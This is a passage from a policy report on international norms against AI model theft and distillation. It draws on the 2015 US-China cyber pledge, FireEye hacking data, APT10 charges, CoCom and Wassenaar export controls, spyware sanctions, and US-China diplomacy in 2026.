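Britain obtained a similar promise during Xi's visit to London in October 2015, Germany in 2016 and Australia in April 2017. The leaders of the G20 (2015) gave the widest version of the promise at Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015, affirming that "no country should conduct or support" theft of this kind. They left out "knowingly", which slightly weakens ignorance as an excuse, although it is hard to support a theft without knowing about it.

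Obama said the United States had drafted the norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. Burke thinks the G20 would probably not have agreed without the earlier US-China deal, because a promise that left out China would have missed the source of more than half of all state-sponsored economic espionage, by some estimates.

Beijing gave up little by agreeing to the pledge, because it had always denied engaging in commercial cyber-theft. Xi also reinterpreted the norm. At a conference in China that December, he mentioned the theft of trade secrets alongside "cyber surveillance" and criticised double standards, using Washington's own rule to complain about the NSA.

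### Did the hacking fall?

The best public count comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it counted 262 cases in which one of these groups got into a victim's network remotely, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. By the Observer Research Foundation's reading of the monthly figures, active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story carried by Fortune, put the fall at 90 percent in two years.

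FireEye could see only the networks of its own customers and of companies that hired it after a break-in. The count also weights every break-in equally, whether the intruder stole nothing or a product's complete designs.

The decline began in mid-2014, before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. Activity dipped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspects that Beijing may have arranged this to avoid embarrassment during the summit. The decline started soon after the indictments of May 2014, which suggests that American pressure mattered. But Xi was also centralising the army's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends, and hacking for a company on the side would have been an obvious target. Burke suggests that Xi may have endorsed the pledge because it helped him with a clean-up he already wanted. FireEye credits a combination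 of the reforms, public exposure and American pressure, but its figures can't separate their effects.

Better concealment would also lower the count. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and the Observer Research Foundation cites reports that work was moving from the army to hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools until June 2016. A third stopped attacking American organisations and turned to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, but kept using American servers. If Beijing had ordered a halt, the groups would probably have changed together, but FireEye found no sign of a coordinated shift.

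Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one case, at an American technology company, the intruders gathered files on navigational software that could have had either a military or a commercial use.

The evidence suggests that the pledge did less to reduce commercial cyber-theft than the threats that came before it. It may have prolonged the decline, but nobody can measure that.

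### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

The first strong evidence of theft after the pledge came in November 2017, when American prosecutors charged three men linked to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. One of them allegedly stole trade secrets from Trimble, an American company, in January 2016, four months after the pledge. The files concerned a way to make location data on phones more accurate, so the theft looks commercial. But the prosecutors didn't allege that the Chinese government was involved, and the pledge covers only theft that involves a government.

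In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China had continued to break into American companies for commercial secrets "in contravention of the agreement", according to Asia Times. President Trump's memorandum that month (Federal Register, 2018) also accused China of conducting and supporting such intrusions. In November the Trade Representative found that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

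CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (April 2018) found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Trade Representative's finding. The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs and looked mainly at whether hackers kept taking commercial information. CNAS compared the hacking with the wording of the pledge, which also requires proof of government support and commercial intent. It suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged Chinese agencies to keep their hackers at a deniable distance.

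The case against two men from the hacking group APT10, announced on 20 December 2018, came closer to meeting those terms. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong allegedly worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau, and the hacking continued into 2018. APT10 broke into managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems, and used them to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. One such breach can expose dozens of firms, so a count like FireEye's could fall while the damage rose.

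Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that this activity violated China's commitment. The list of victims supports him, because it includes banks, mining companies and makers of medical equipment and packaging, most of which are hard to explain as military targets. He named no Chinese company that had received the data, but he noted that many targets were in sectors that Beijing's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had singled out. That plan covers ten broad industries, so almost any large hacking campaign would overlap with it to some extent.

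Rosenstein also said that more than 90 percent of the department's economic-espionage cases over seven years involved China, though that figure depends on which cases prosecutors pursue as well as on who steals. ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018) reported that the United States was holding off for the time being on sanctions against those who had benefited from the thefts. To impose them, it would have had to identify the beneficiaries, which it would also need to do to prove intent.

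### Accusing together

The governments to which China had made its promises had no court to go to and were reluctant to use sanctions. That left joint attribution, in which several governments publicly blame the same state for the same hacking.

Britain's accusation of December 2018 moved from technical evidence to a political judgement. The National Cyber Security Centre was almost certain that APT10 had carried out the campaign, and thought it "highly likely" that the group had a lasting relationship with the Ministry of State Security and worked to meet the state's requirements. From this and the broader context, British ministers "made the judgement" that the Chinese ministry was responsible (quoted in Security Boulevard, *‘Five Eyes’ Countries Attribute APT10 Attacks to Chinese Intelligence Service*, 2018). The United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan issued statements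 at about the same time.

The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* cites the 2015 bilateral promise and the G20 text. The Australian government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) calls on China to uphold the G20 commitment and its 2017 reaffirmation. The pledge let both governments object to a broken promise as well as to the hacking.

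In July 2021 a larger group, including the European Union and NATO, blamed China for hacking that included the compromise of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, but the members' accusations differed. The UK government held state-backed groups responsible and asked Beijing to reaffirm its 2015 commitments. The EU said the activity came from Chinese territory and urged Beijing not to allow it.

In March 2024, the United States, Britain and New Zealand accused China of a series of cyber breaches, and Washington and London also sanctioned a company in Wuhan. American prosecutors charged seven people, whom they linked to a group called APT31, over what they called a 14-year campaign of economic espionage and foreign intelligence. James and Graham (2024) reported the charges and China's angry denials.

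The broadest accusation came in August 2025, when agencies from thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan, Poland and Spain, published an advisory on hackers who had broken into telecoms networks around the world. The agencies named three Chinese companies that they said supplied the army and the Ministry of State Security. They said the hackers aimed to let Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements. Under the distinction that Washington defended in 2015, this is security espionage rather than commercial theft, so the agencies could not accuse Beijing of breaking the pledge.

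Joint attribution has a poor record as a deterrent. The British government said in 2021 that Beijing had ignored repeated calls to stop and had let its hackers increase the scale of their attacks. Joint statements may have prevented something worse, but there is no way to know. They do help potential victims, because they usually include technical details that network defenders can use.

Three US agencies issued the distillation advisory of September 2026, and no ally joined them. Allied governments have not explained why. One possible reason is that the evidence comes largely from American companies' account records, which a foreign agency would have to examine before vouching for them. Another is that these agencies normally attribute break-ins, whereas the accused laboratories mostly bought access under false pretences. Beijing therefore had to answer only the United States, its main commercial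 rival in AI.

### What the pledge covers in model copying

The pledge reaches some kinds of weight theft and very little distillation.

| What happens | Does the 2015 hacking pledge cover it? |
|---|---|
| State hackers take a weights file and give it to a company | Yes |
| State hackers take a weights file only for the army | No, because the intent isn't commercial |
| State agents pay an employee to carry the file out on a drive | Probably not, though the economic clause does |
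| Private hackers take the file while the government looks on | No, unless the government helped |
| A laboratory extracts hidden reasoning through an exploit, with state help | Arguably, since the reasoning is confidential |
| A laboratory distils ordinary answers through false accounts, with state help | Doubtful, since the provider sends those answers to customers |
| A laboratory does either without state help | No |

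On present evidence, the known campaigns belong in the last row of the table. The US agencies think it likely that the Chinese government knew about them, but knowing about a campaign is not enough to "knowingly support" it, and the G20 wording also requires support. Even with proof of state help, the United States would still have to argue that answers bought from an AI service are stolen intellectual property.

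Weight theft by state hackers fits the pledge's wording much better, but the intent requirement could defeat an accusation here too. Washington justifies its controls on AI chips by the military value of advanced AI. If a frontier model is a military asset, Beijing can say that it took one for security reasons, and the pledge does not prohibit spying for that purpose. If a laboratory later sold a product built on the stolen weights, the sale would be good evidence of commercial intent, but that evidence would take time to appear, and the thief could hide the model's origin by training it further.

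Two neglected parts of the 2015 texts apply better to distillation. Under the cooperation clause, Washington could ask Beijing to investigate specific resellers or laboratories. Beijing could reply that breaking an American company's terms of service isn't "malicious cyber activity", but China's own ban on getting data by fraud would make that reply harder to defend.

The clause telling companies not to profit from technology "by illegal methods" applies to the use of false accounts for the same reason. But Beijing could cite the clause against US companies, and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is the obvious example.

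## What do joint export-control regimes show about controlling technology that travels as data?

Joint export controls restrict sellers, unlike the 2015 pledge, in which governments promised not to steal certain things. A group of governments agrees on a list of goods and know-how, and each restricts exports of them by its own companies. Governments designed these arrangements for weapons and machines and have since tried to extend them to software.

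### CoCom and the propeller machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement", because no treaty stood behind it. Members kept three secret lists, for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and applied them through their own export laws. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others. The United States used this veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*

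CoCom had no power to punish a member, and each member decided which sales to submit for review. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The U.S. government refused, then relented when it learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France. It asked CoCom for an exception. The French had sold their presses without asking CoCom, but because they never admitted it, CoCom denied the exception.

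CoCom's worst failure came in the 1980s. After an American spy ring told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter propellers. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell it four milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to run them. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that these had two. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) adds that the company sold the Soviets four more machines in 1983, described as drilling equipment.

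Each of the nine-axis machines stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

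The rule was clear, but hardly anyone checked compliance. Wrubel reports that Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. A Japanese newspaper reported that ministry staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get round CoCom's rules. Bown (2023) writes that few NATO members enforced their laws adequately. In September 1987 the White House argued that the real problem was "the shortcomings of national export control systems" and that allied governments had to fix them (Reagan Library, 1987).

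Under pressure, Norway and Japan fixed some of the weaknesses in their export controls. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and proposed to increase its licensing staff by half. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. In 1988 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba or Kongsberg for three years.

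Online AI services have a similar weak point, except that the customer lies instead of the seller. Toshiba Machine deceived its own government to win business, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI want to turn away customers who would copy their models. That should make enforcement easier, since the sellers have their own reasons to check. But the resellers in Hong Kong and Singapore do want the business, and no official there is responsible for checking what they sell or to whom.

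CoCom also did little about theft. Wrubel cites an estimate that the Soviet Union obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents through illicit channels from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. She adds that the Soviets were becoming more interested in the knowledge needed to make products than in the finished products themselves.

### Wassenaar and hacking software

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took its place in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each member then licenses exports under its own law. Wassenaar doesn't target any particular country, and no member can block another's sale. According to the trade magazine American Machinist, the result in the mid to late 1990s was that the US government refused nearly half of the licence applications to sell machine tools to Chinese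 customers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs.

At first the Wassenaar lists covered software mainly when it went with controlled hardware. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add hacking tools, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Human-rights groups had sued a French company over surveillance equipment in Libya and pressed London to restrict similar exports. The new controls were aimed at companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold governments tools for breaking into people's phones and computers.

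The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. They left the software itself uncontrolled so that nobody would need a licence for having a virus on a laptop. According to slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the list instead covered systems for the "generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software, software that does the same, and "technology" for developing intrusion software.

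The last item caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone usually proves it by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, and many exploits fit the definition. An explanation of how the exploit works could then count as controlled technology, and sending it from Berlin to the phone's maker in California might be an export. Wassenaar exempts information that is already public, but responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, so the rule most burdened those who handled flaws properly. Negotiators told Just Security they had meant to curb trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that security researchers use.

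The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and received 264 comments. Many warned that the rule would discourage research by people who look for flaws to fix them, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). The United States did not adopt the rule and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the wording.

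In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", as quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped with the rewrite, told CyberScoop that researchers doing either would no longer need to worry about licences. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* still described the wording as too broad. The United States adopted its own version of the control only in October 2021, eight years after the members first agreed on it. The US version exempts many ordinary sales of security tools but is stricter when the buyer is a government in a country of concern.

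In 2023 German prosecutors used the control to charge four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company was already insolvent by then.

A rule on distillation would run into the same drafting problem. The code that breaks into a phone looks the same whether a criminal or the phone's maker uses it, and the prompts of someone copying a model are just as hard to tell from an ordinary customer's. Wassenaar's members eventually solved part of the problem by exempting particular purposes, such as reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it. That was feasible because such reports have a recognisable form. A similar exemption would be harder to apply to distillation, because a company that buys a million answers about programming doesn't have to tell anyone what they are for.

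### Russia's veto

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control lists, and Russia has blocked several important ones since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't expel Russia because, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains, the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any such decision would need the consent of all 42 members. Even without a veto, adding a technology can take up to three years.

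Wassenaar members still agree on less contentious matters. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and dropped controls on some underwater lights, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The arrangement has also been useful as a forum. According to SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, members discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors there, failed to adopt them together, and then wrote them into national and EU law. The US government has been less interested in this work under President Trump. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

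The EU has found a way round the veto. Its common list used to follow the international regimes, so a Russian veto in Vienna could keep an item off the list in Brussels. The member states now make commitments to one another outside the regimes, and the European Commission adds the items as EU-only entries. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the latest set, which took effect on 20 November 2026. It already covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. It now also covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of

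$$\frac{4{,}800}{800} = 6.0,$$

so its maker needs a licence. An exporter can do this sum from a data sheet, and so can a customs officer. Nobody has proposed a comparable number for a chatbot's answer.

### Small groups of suppliers

Governments have also skipped the large regimes and dealt only with the countries that make the item. Chipmaking equipment is the main example, because a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all the advanced machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. After American pressure, the Japanese and Dutch governments introduced licence requirements in 2023. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* called an agreement among the three a "de facto mini export control regime".

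Such a group forms quickly, but members can still disagree about how far to go. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Dutch government rejected it in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, which sells a good deal to China (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

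Washington had tried a gentler method in September 2024. The Commerce Department imposed worldwide licence requirements on 24 items in quantum computing, chipmaking and metal 3D printing, but exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* calls the exemption "somewhat novel" because it rewards countries for matching controls that no regime has adopted. According to CSIS, eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls by the end of 2024, nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. France moved first, in February 2024, and Norway followed in October, so the group formed in less time than Wassenaar often takes to agree on one item.

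Much of the drafting was already done, though, because the governments had discussed the same items in Vienna. They also had licensing offices that exporters were used to dealing with. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 others have weak oversight.

The exemption wouldn't transfer easily to AI services. The Commerce Department doesn't normally treat an answer from an online model as an export, so Washington has no licence requirement to waive in return for Singapore's help with resellers. The June 2026 order that switched off Anthropic's best models shows that Washington could create such a requirement. The governments that afterwards asked for a trusted-partner channel were in effect asking for an exemption of this kind.

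### Spyware sellers that move

Commercial spyware resembles an AI service more than a milling machine does, because a vendor can run it from servers in one country for a client in another and can reopen under a new name. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project, which maps the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home, and that investors' money crosses borders in ways that hide ownership.

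The United States has therefore increasingly targeted spyware vendors for their conduct, wherever they are based. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List for supplying spyware that governments had used against journalists, activists and officials. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware, including American products, that posed a security risk or that foreign governments had misused. Since February 2024 the State Department has been able to refuse visas to people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Intellexa, a group of companies with branches in several European countries, and on its founder.

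These measures hurt some vendors. The listing frightened NSO's lenders, and an American defence contractor dropped talks to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. Intellexa's spyware seemed to fade after the sanctions, but within months security researchers saw its servers running again. In 2024 an American federal judge found that NSO had broken computer-fraud law by using WhatsApp's servers to infect about 1,400 phones, and in 2025 the court ordered it to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO had reason to care about the rulings because it wanted American customers and investors, but a small reseller with neither would have much less reason to.

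Britain and France took the matter to other governments through the Pall Mall Process, which they launched in London in February 2024. Its code of practice for states followed in April 2025 and is "voluntary and non-binding" (UK government, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, 2025). The code had 21 supporters at first, according to the French foreign ministry, and 27 by July 2026 (Panagiotopoulos, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, 2026). Israel and India, where important vendors are headquartered, have stayed out. The Record reports the complaint that the companies taking part aren't the ones whose products cause concern.

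The code has no enforcement mechanism. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Panagiotopoulos that many governments consider these tools important to their security and are unlikely to accept one. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, identifies 48 governments that pursue their critics abroad and finds that at least 19 of them use commercial spyware. The governments that would have to enforce the code also buy the tools. AI presents a similar problem, though the users' motives are more innocent. Ministries and companies in many countries use cheap Chinese models and don't want to ask how the developers trained them.

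The Atlantic Council concludes from this record that AI controls built only around named countries and companies are already out of date. It wants to keep export controls but have them cover the whole market, including resellers and investors, and follow the people involved, because spyware founders and staff tend to reappear at new companies.

The advice about people suits resellers well, since a transfer station is little more than a few operators with accounts and a payment page. It suits laboratories less well, because Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't moved or changed their names and remain in China, where American measures against them are hardest to enforce. Distillation also differs from spyware in the evidence it leaves, which is in the provider's own records rather than on a victim's phone that researchers can examine.

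### What made controls work?

The precedents suggest that joint controls hold best when a few suppliers sell an item that officials can count, their governments fear the same buyer, and their licensing laws are already similar. Chipmaking equipment comes close to meeting all four conditions, but the allies still disagree about how to control it. AI services and open-weight models meet far fewer of these conditions.

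| Condition | Advanced chipmaking machines | Answers from online models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, in three countries | Few developers, many intermediaries | No, anyone with a copy can supply one |
| Countable item | Yes | Countable, but the count says little about purpose | No |
| Shared view of the threat | Partly | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Similar domestic law | Yes | Not on exports; more so on fraud | Yes, but the rules exempt published software |

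The small number of developers is the most encouraging factor for controlling online models. The answers that copiers most want come from three American companies, all under one government's authority. But those answers pass through intermediaries that can store and resell them. By contrast, ASML doesn't sell through thousands of unknown intermediaries, and it knows where its machines are because it installs and maintains them.

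Providers count answers because they charge by the token, but that count doesn't measure what a control would be meant to stop. A chip has the same processing power whoever buys it, whereas an answer becomes training data only if the buyer later trains a model on it. Limiting each customer's volume wouldn't help much either, because someone copying a model can split the work among thousands of accounts, as the Alibaba operators did. A physical export such as a 220-tonne milling machine can't be divided that way. The former US control on model weights set a threshold based on the computation used in training, but distillation lowers the computation a developer needs, so a copied model might well have stayed under it.

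CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet Union was dangerous but disagreed about how much trade to give up. One reason, according to Wrubel, is that trade with the Eastern bloc made up 1.7 percent of American exports but 2 to 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The costs of distillation fall even more unevenly, because American companies lose revenue while businesses in allied countries get capable models cheaply. An ally might still worry about Chinese military use or models with weak safeguards, which are easier concerns to share than Anthropic's lost sales.

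Export rules give governments almost nothing to harmonise, because the United States itself hasn't settled whether an AI model's answer counts as an export. Rules against fraud and unauthorised access are much more alike across countries. They are also closer to how Washington has treated spyware, where the penalty depends on what someone did.

Export controls miss open-weight models for a simpler reason. Wassenaar exempts software and technology in the public domain, and American export rules make a similar exception for published material. CSIS observes that such systems lack the physical chokepoints that controls rely on and that much of the information is already public. Since nobody can recall a published file, only the developer's own government is well placed to act before release. For Kimi K3 that was the Chinese government, and China is outside Wassenaar. China applied to join in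 the 2000s, but members worried about its record on arms proliferation, and SIPRI reports that the application stalled.

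## What could countries agree on about model theft, and would it hold?

The companies that the United States accuses of copying AI models are based in China, which is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement. An agreement could change what those companies do only with China's consent or help from the countries their traffic passes through. China and those countries could all benefit from a rule about copying, but they want different things from it.

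### What each government wants

Washington wants to punish covert, large-scale distillation without giving up open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration's July 2026 statements that way, although officials had earlier considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List because of risks from their open models. U.S. intelligence agencies probably also want to study China's best closed models, though officials don't advertise this interest, and a broad ban on taking weights would bind those agencies too.

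American officials don't always sound alarmed. On the day of the September advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). An ally could take that as a reason to put little effort into the problem.

Beijing doesn't accept that distillation needs a rule. In its September reply, the commerce ministry argued that the technique helps developing countries catch up and that American security agencies were using state power on behalf of particular companies, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry offered talks "based on the principles of equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation" and threatened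 countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext.

A ban on weight theft would be easier for Beijing to accept. It has always denied commercial hacking, so promising not to do it would require no change of position, as with its 2015 pledge. China is also starting to have weights worth protecting. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users.

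The European Union mostly wants dependable access to American models while it builds its own computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the G7 in June that both sides gain if Europeans use the best models. A norm against model theft could draw on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a general-purpose model on. Under the Commission's 2025 template, the summary covers whether they used synthetic data, including through distillation, and which models produced it. The requirement also applies to open-weight models offered in Europe.

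Britain and Japan have joined the United States in accusing China of commercial hacking, but neither is known to have endorsed the American accusations about distillation. British officials have tested Kimi K3's safeguards, and may care more about what such a model can do than about who lost revenue. Japan's copyright act lets developers train on protected works more freely than most countries' laws do, so a rule that treats training on someone else's text as theft would fit poorly with Japanese law.

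South Korea has already had to decide what counts as copying. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped Naver from a state-funded contest to build a national model because Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen, including its weights. Qwen's weights are open, so nobody called this theft. The ministry's concern was different from Washington's: it wanted a model that didn't depend on a foreign supplier.

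Singapore won't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server companies about who would end up with the machines, which may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore would therefore be doing what it already does if it followed a norm against fraud, but it would have to take sides if it agreed to blacklist Alibaba's subsidiary.

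Governments elsewhere have less reason to join anything that looks aimed at China. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The diplomacy of 2026

In a cable of 24 April, the State Department told American diplomats around the world to raise the extraction and distillation of American models with their hosts. It wanted to warn foreigners about using models distilled this way and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", as quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The department argued that such models match the originals only on selected tests, and that the copiers remove security measures and the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The last phrase echoes President Trump's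 2025 order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy and probably meant little to most foreign ministries.

According to Reuters, the cable didn't ask other governments to commit to anything. Only China's government is known to have responded publicly. Fudan University criticised the broader effort, which it sees as Washington extending a domestic policy agenda into its diplomacy.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing three weeks later and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement.

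In June the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* calls this a possible way round the American restrictions. The talks were about who may use the models, and the reports don't mention copying them.

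American officials raised the complaint about copying with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some collection of American models' output could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting where the conduct was such theft, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times. It made no concrete commitment.

That conditional offer is the closest the two governments are known to have come to agreeing. The dispute then becomes who decides what counts as theft, and Chinese courts could settle some cases under existing law. A court could find that a laboratory obtained data by fraud without Beijing conceding anything about distillation as a technique.

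Observers expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House fact sheet instead announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two results, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

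Bessent said before the November meeting that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found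 no details of what they would contain or when negotiators would write them.

None of the AI outcomes reported from the three summits mentions model theft. The two governments have discussed it in Chengdu and through formal complaints, but their presidents have publicly agreed only on subjects where neither accuses the other of wrongdoing.

The next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at a Trump resort near Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump has said that Xi will come, and Russia is sending its foreign minister (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The American hosts have cut the agenda to deregulation, energy and new technology, including AI (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). The focus on deregulation makes the summit unlikely to adopt a new rule on model theft, although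 Trump and Xi could still agree on one in a side meeting.

### Three formats

Governments could write a norm among friendly countries, between Washington and Beijing, or for everyone.

| | Like-minded group | US–China pledge | G20 or UN norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely members | G7 countries, perhaps Australia and South Korea | The two countries that matter most | Nearly everyone, if the text is vague |
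| What members could enforce | Fraud law and customer checks against intermediaries at home | Sanctions, mineral controls and tariffs against each other | Very little |
| Main weakness | Binds neither mainland China nor Hong Kong | Each side judges its own conduct | Any large member can water it down |

A like-minded group of countries could act soonest on resellers, because a routing company in London or Tokyo already has to obey local fraud law and wants to keep its contracts with American providers. The difficulty is that Washington might ask the group to boycott Chinese models in return. MacCarthy expects an American campaign for a worldwide boycott to fail, because the June order showed other countries that they might lose access to American models overnight. If members promised only to act against false accounts, they could keep using Chinese models such as Kimi.

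Washington could also reward members of such a group for policing resellers. They could become the "trusted partners" discussed at the G7 and get a promise that the US government won't cut off their access to American AI without notice. Singapore, which hosts many of the intermediaries, has more reason to accept this bargain than a list of companies to shun. But it might still decline, because China would see accepting as choosing sides.

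A US–China pledge would cover the accused companies' home government, and each side could retaliate if the other cheated. But the measures that could enforce the pledge also support the truce over tariffs and minerals, so neither president would lightly use them over 150,000 prompts, or even 150 million. Between summits, the pledge's strength would depend on the complaining side's willingness to risk the rest of the relationship.

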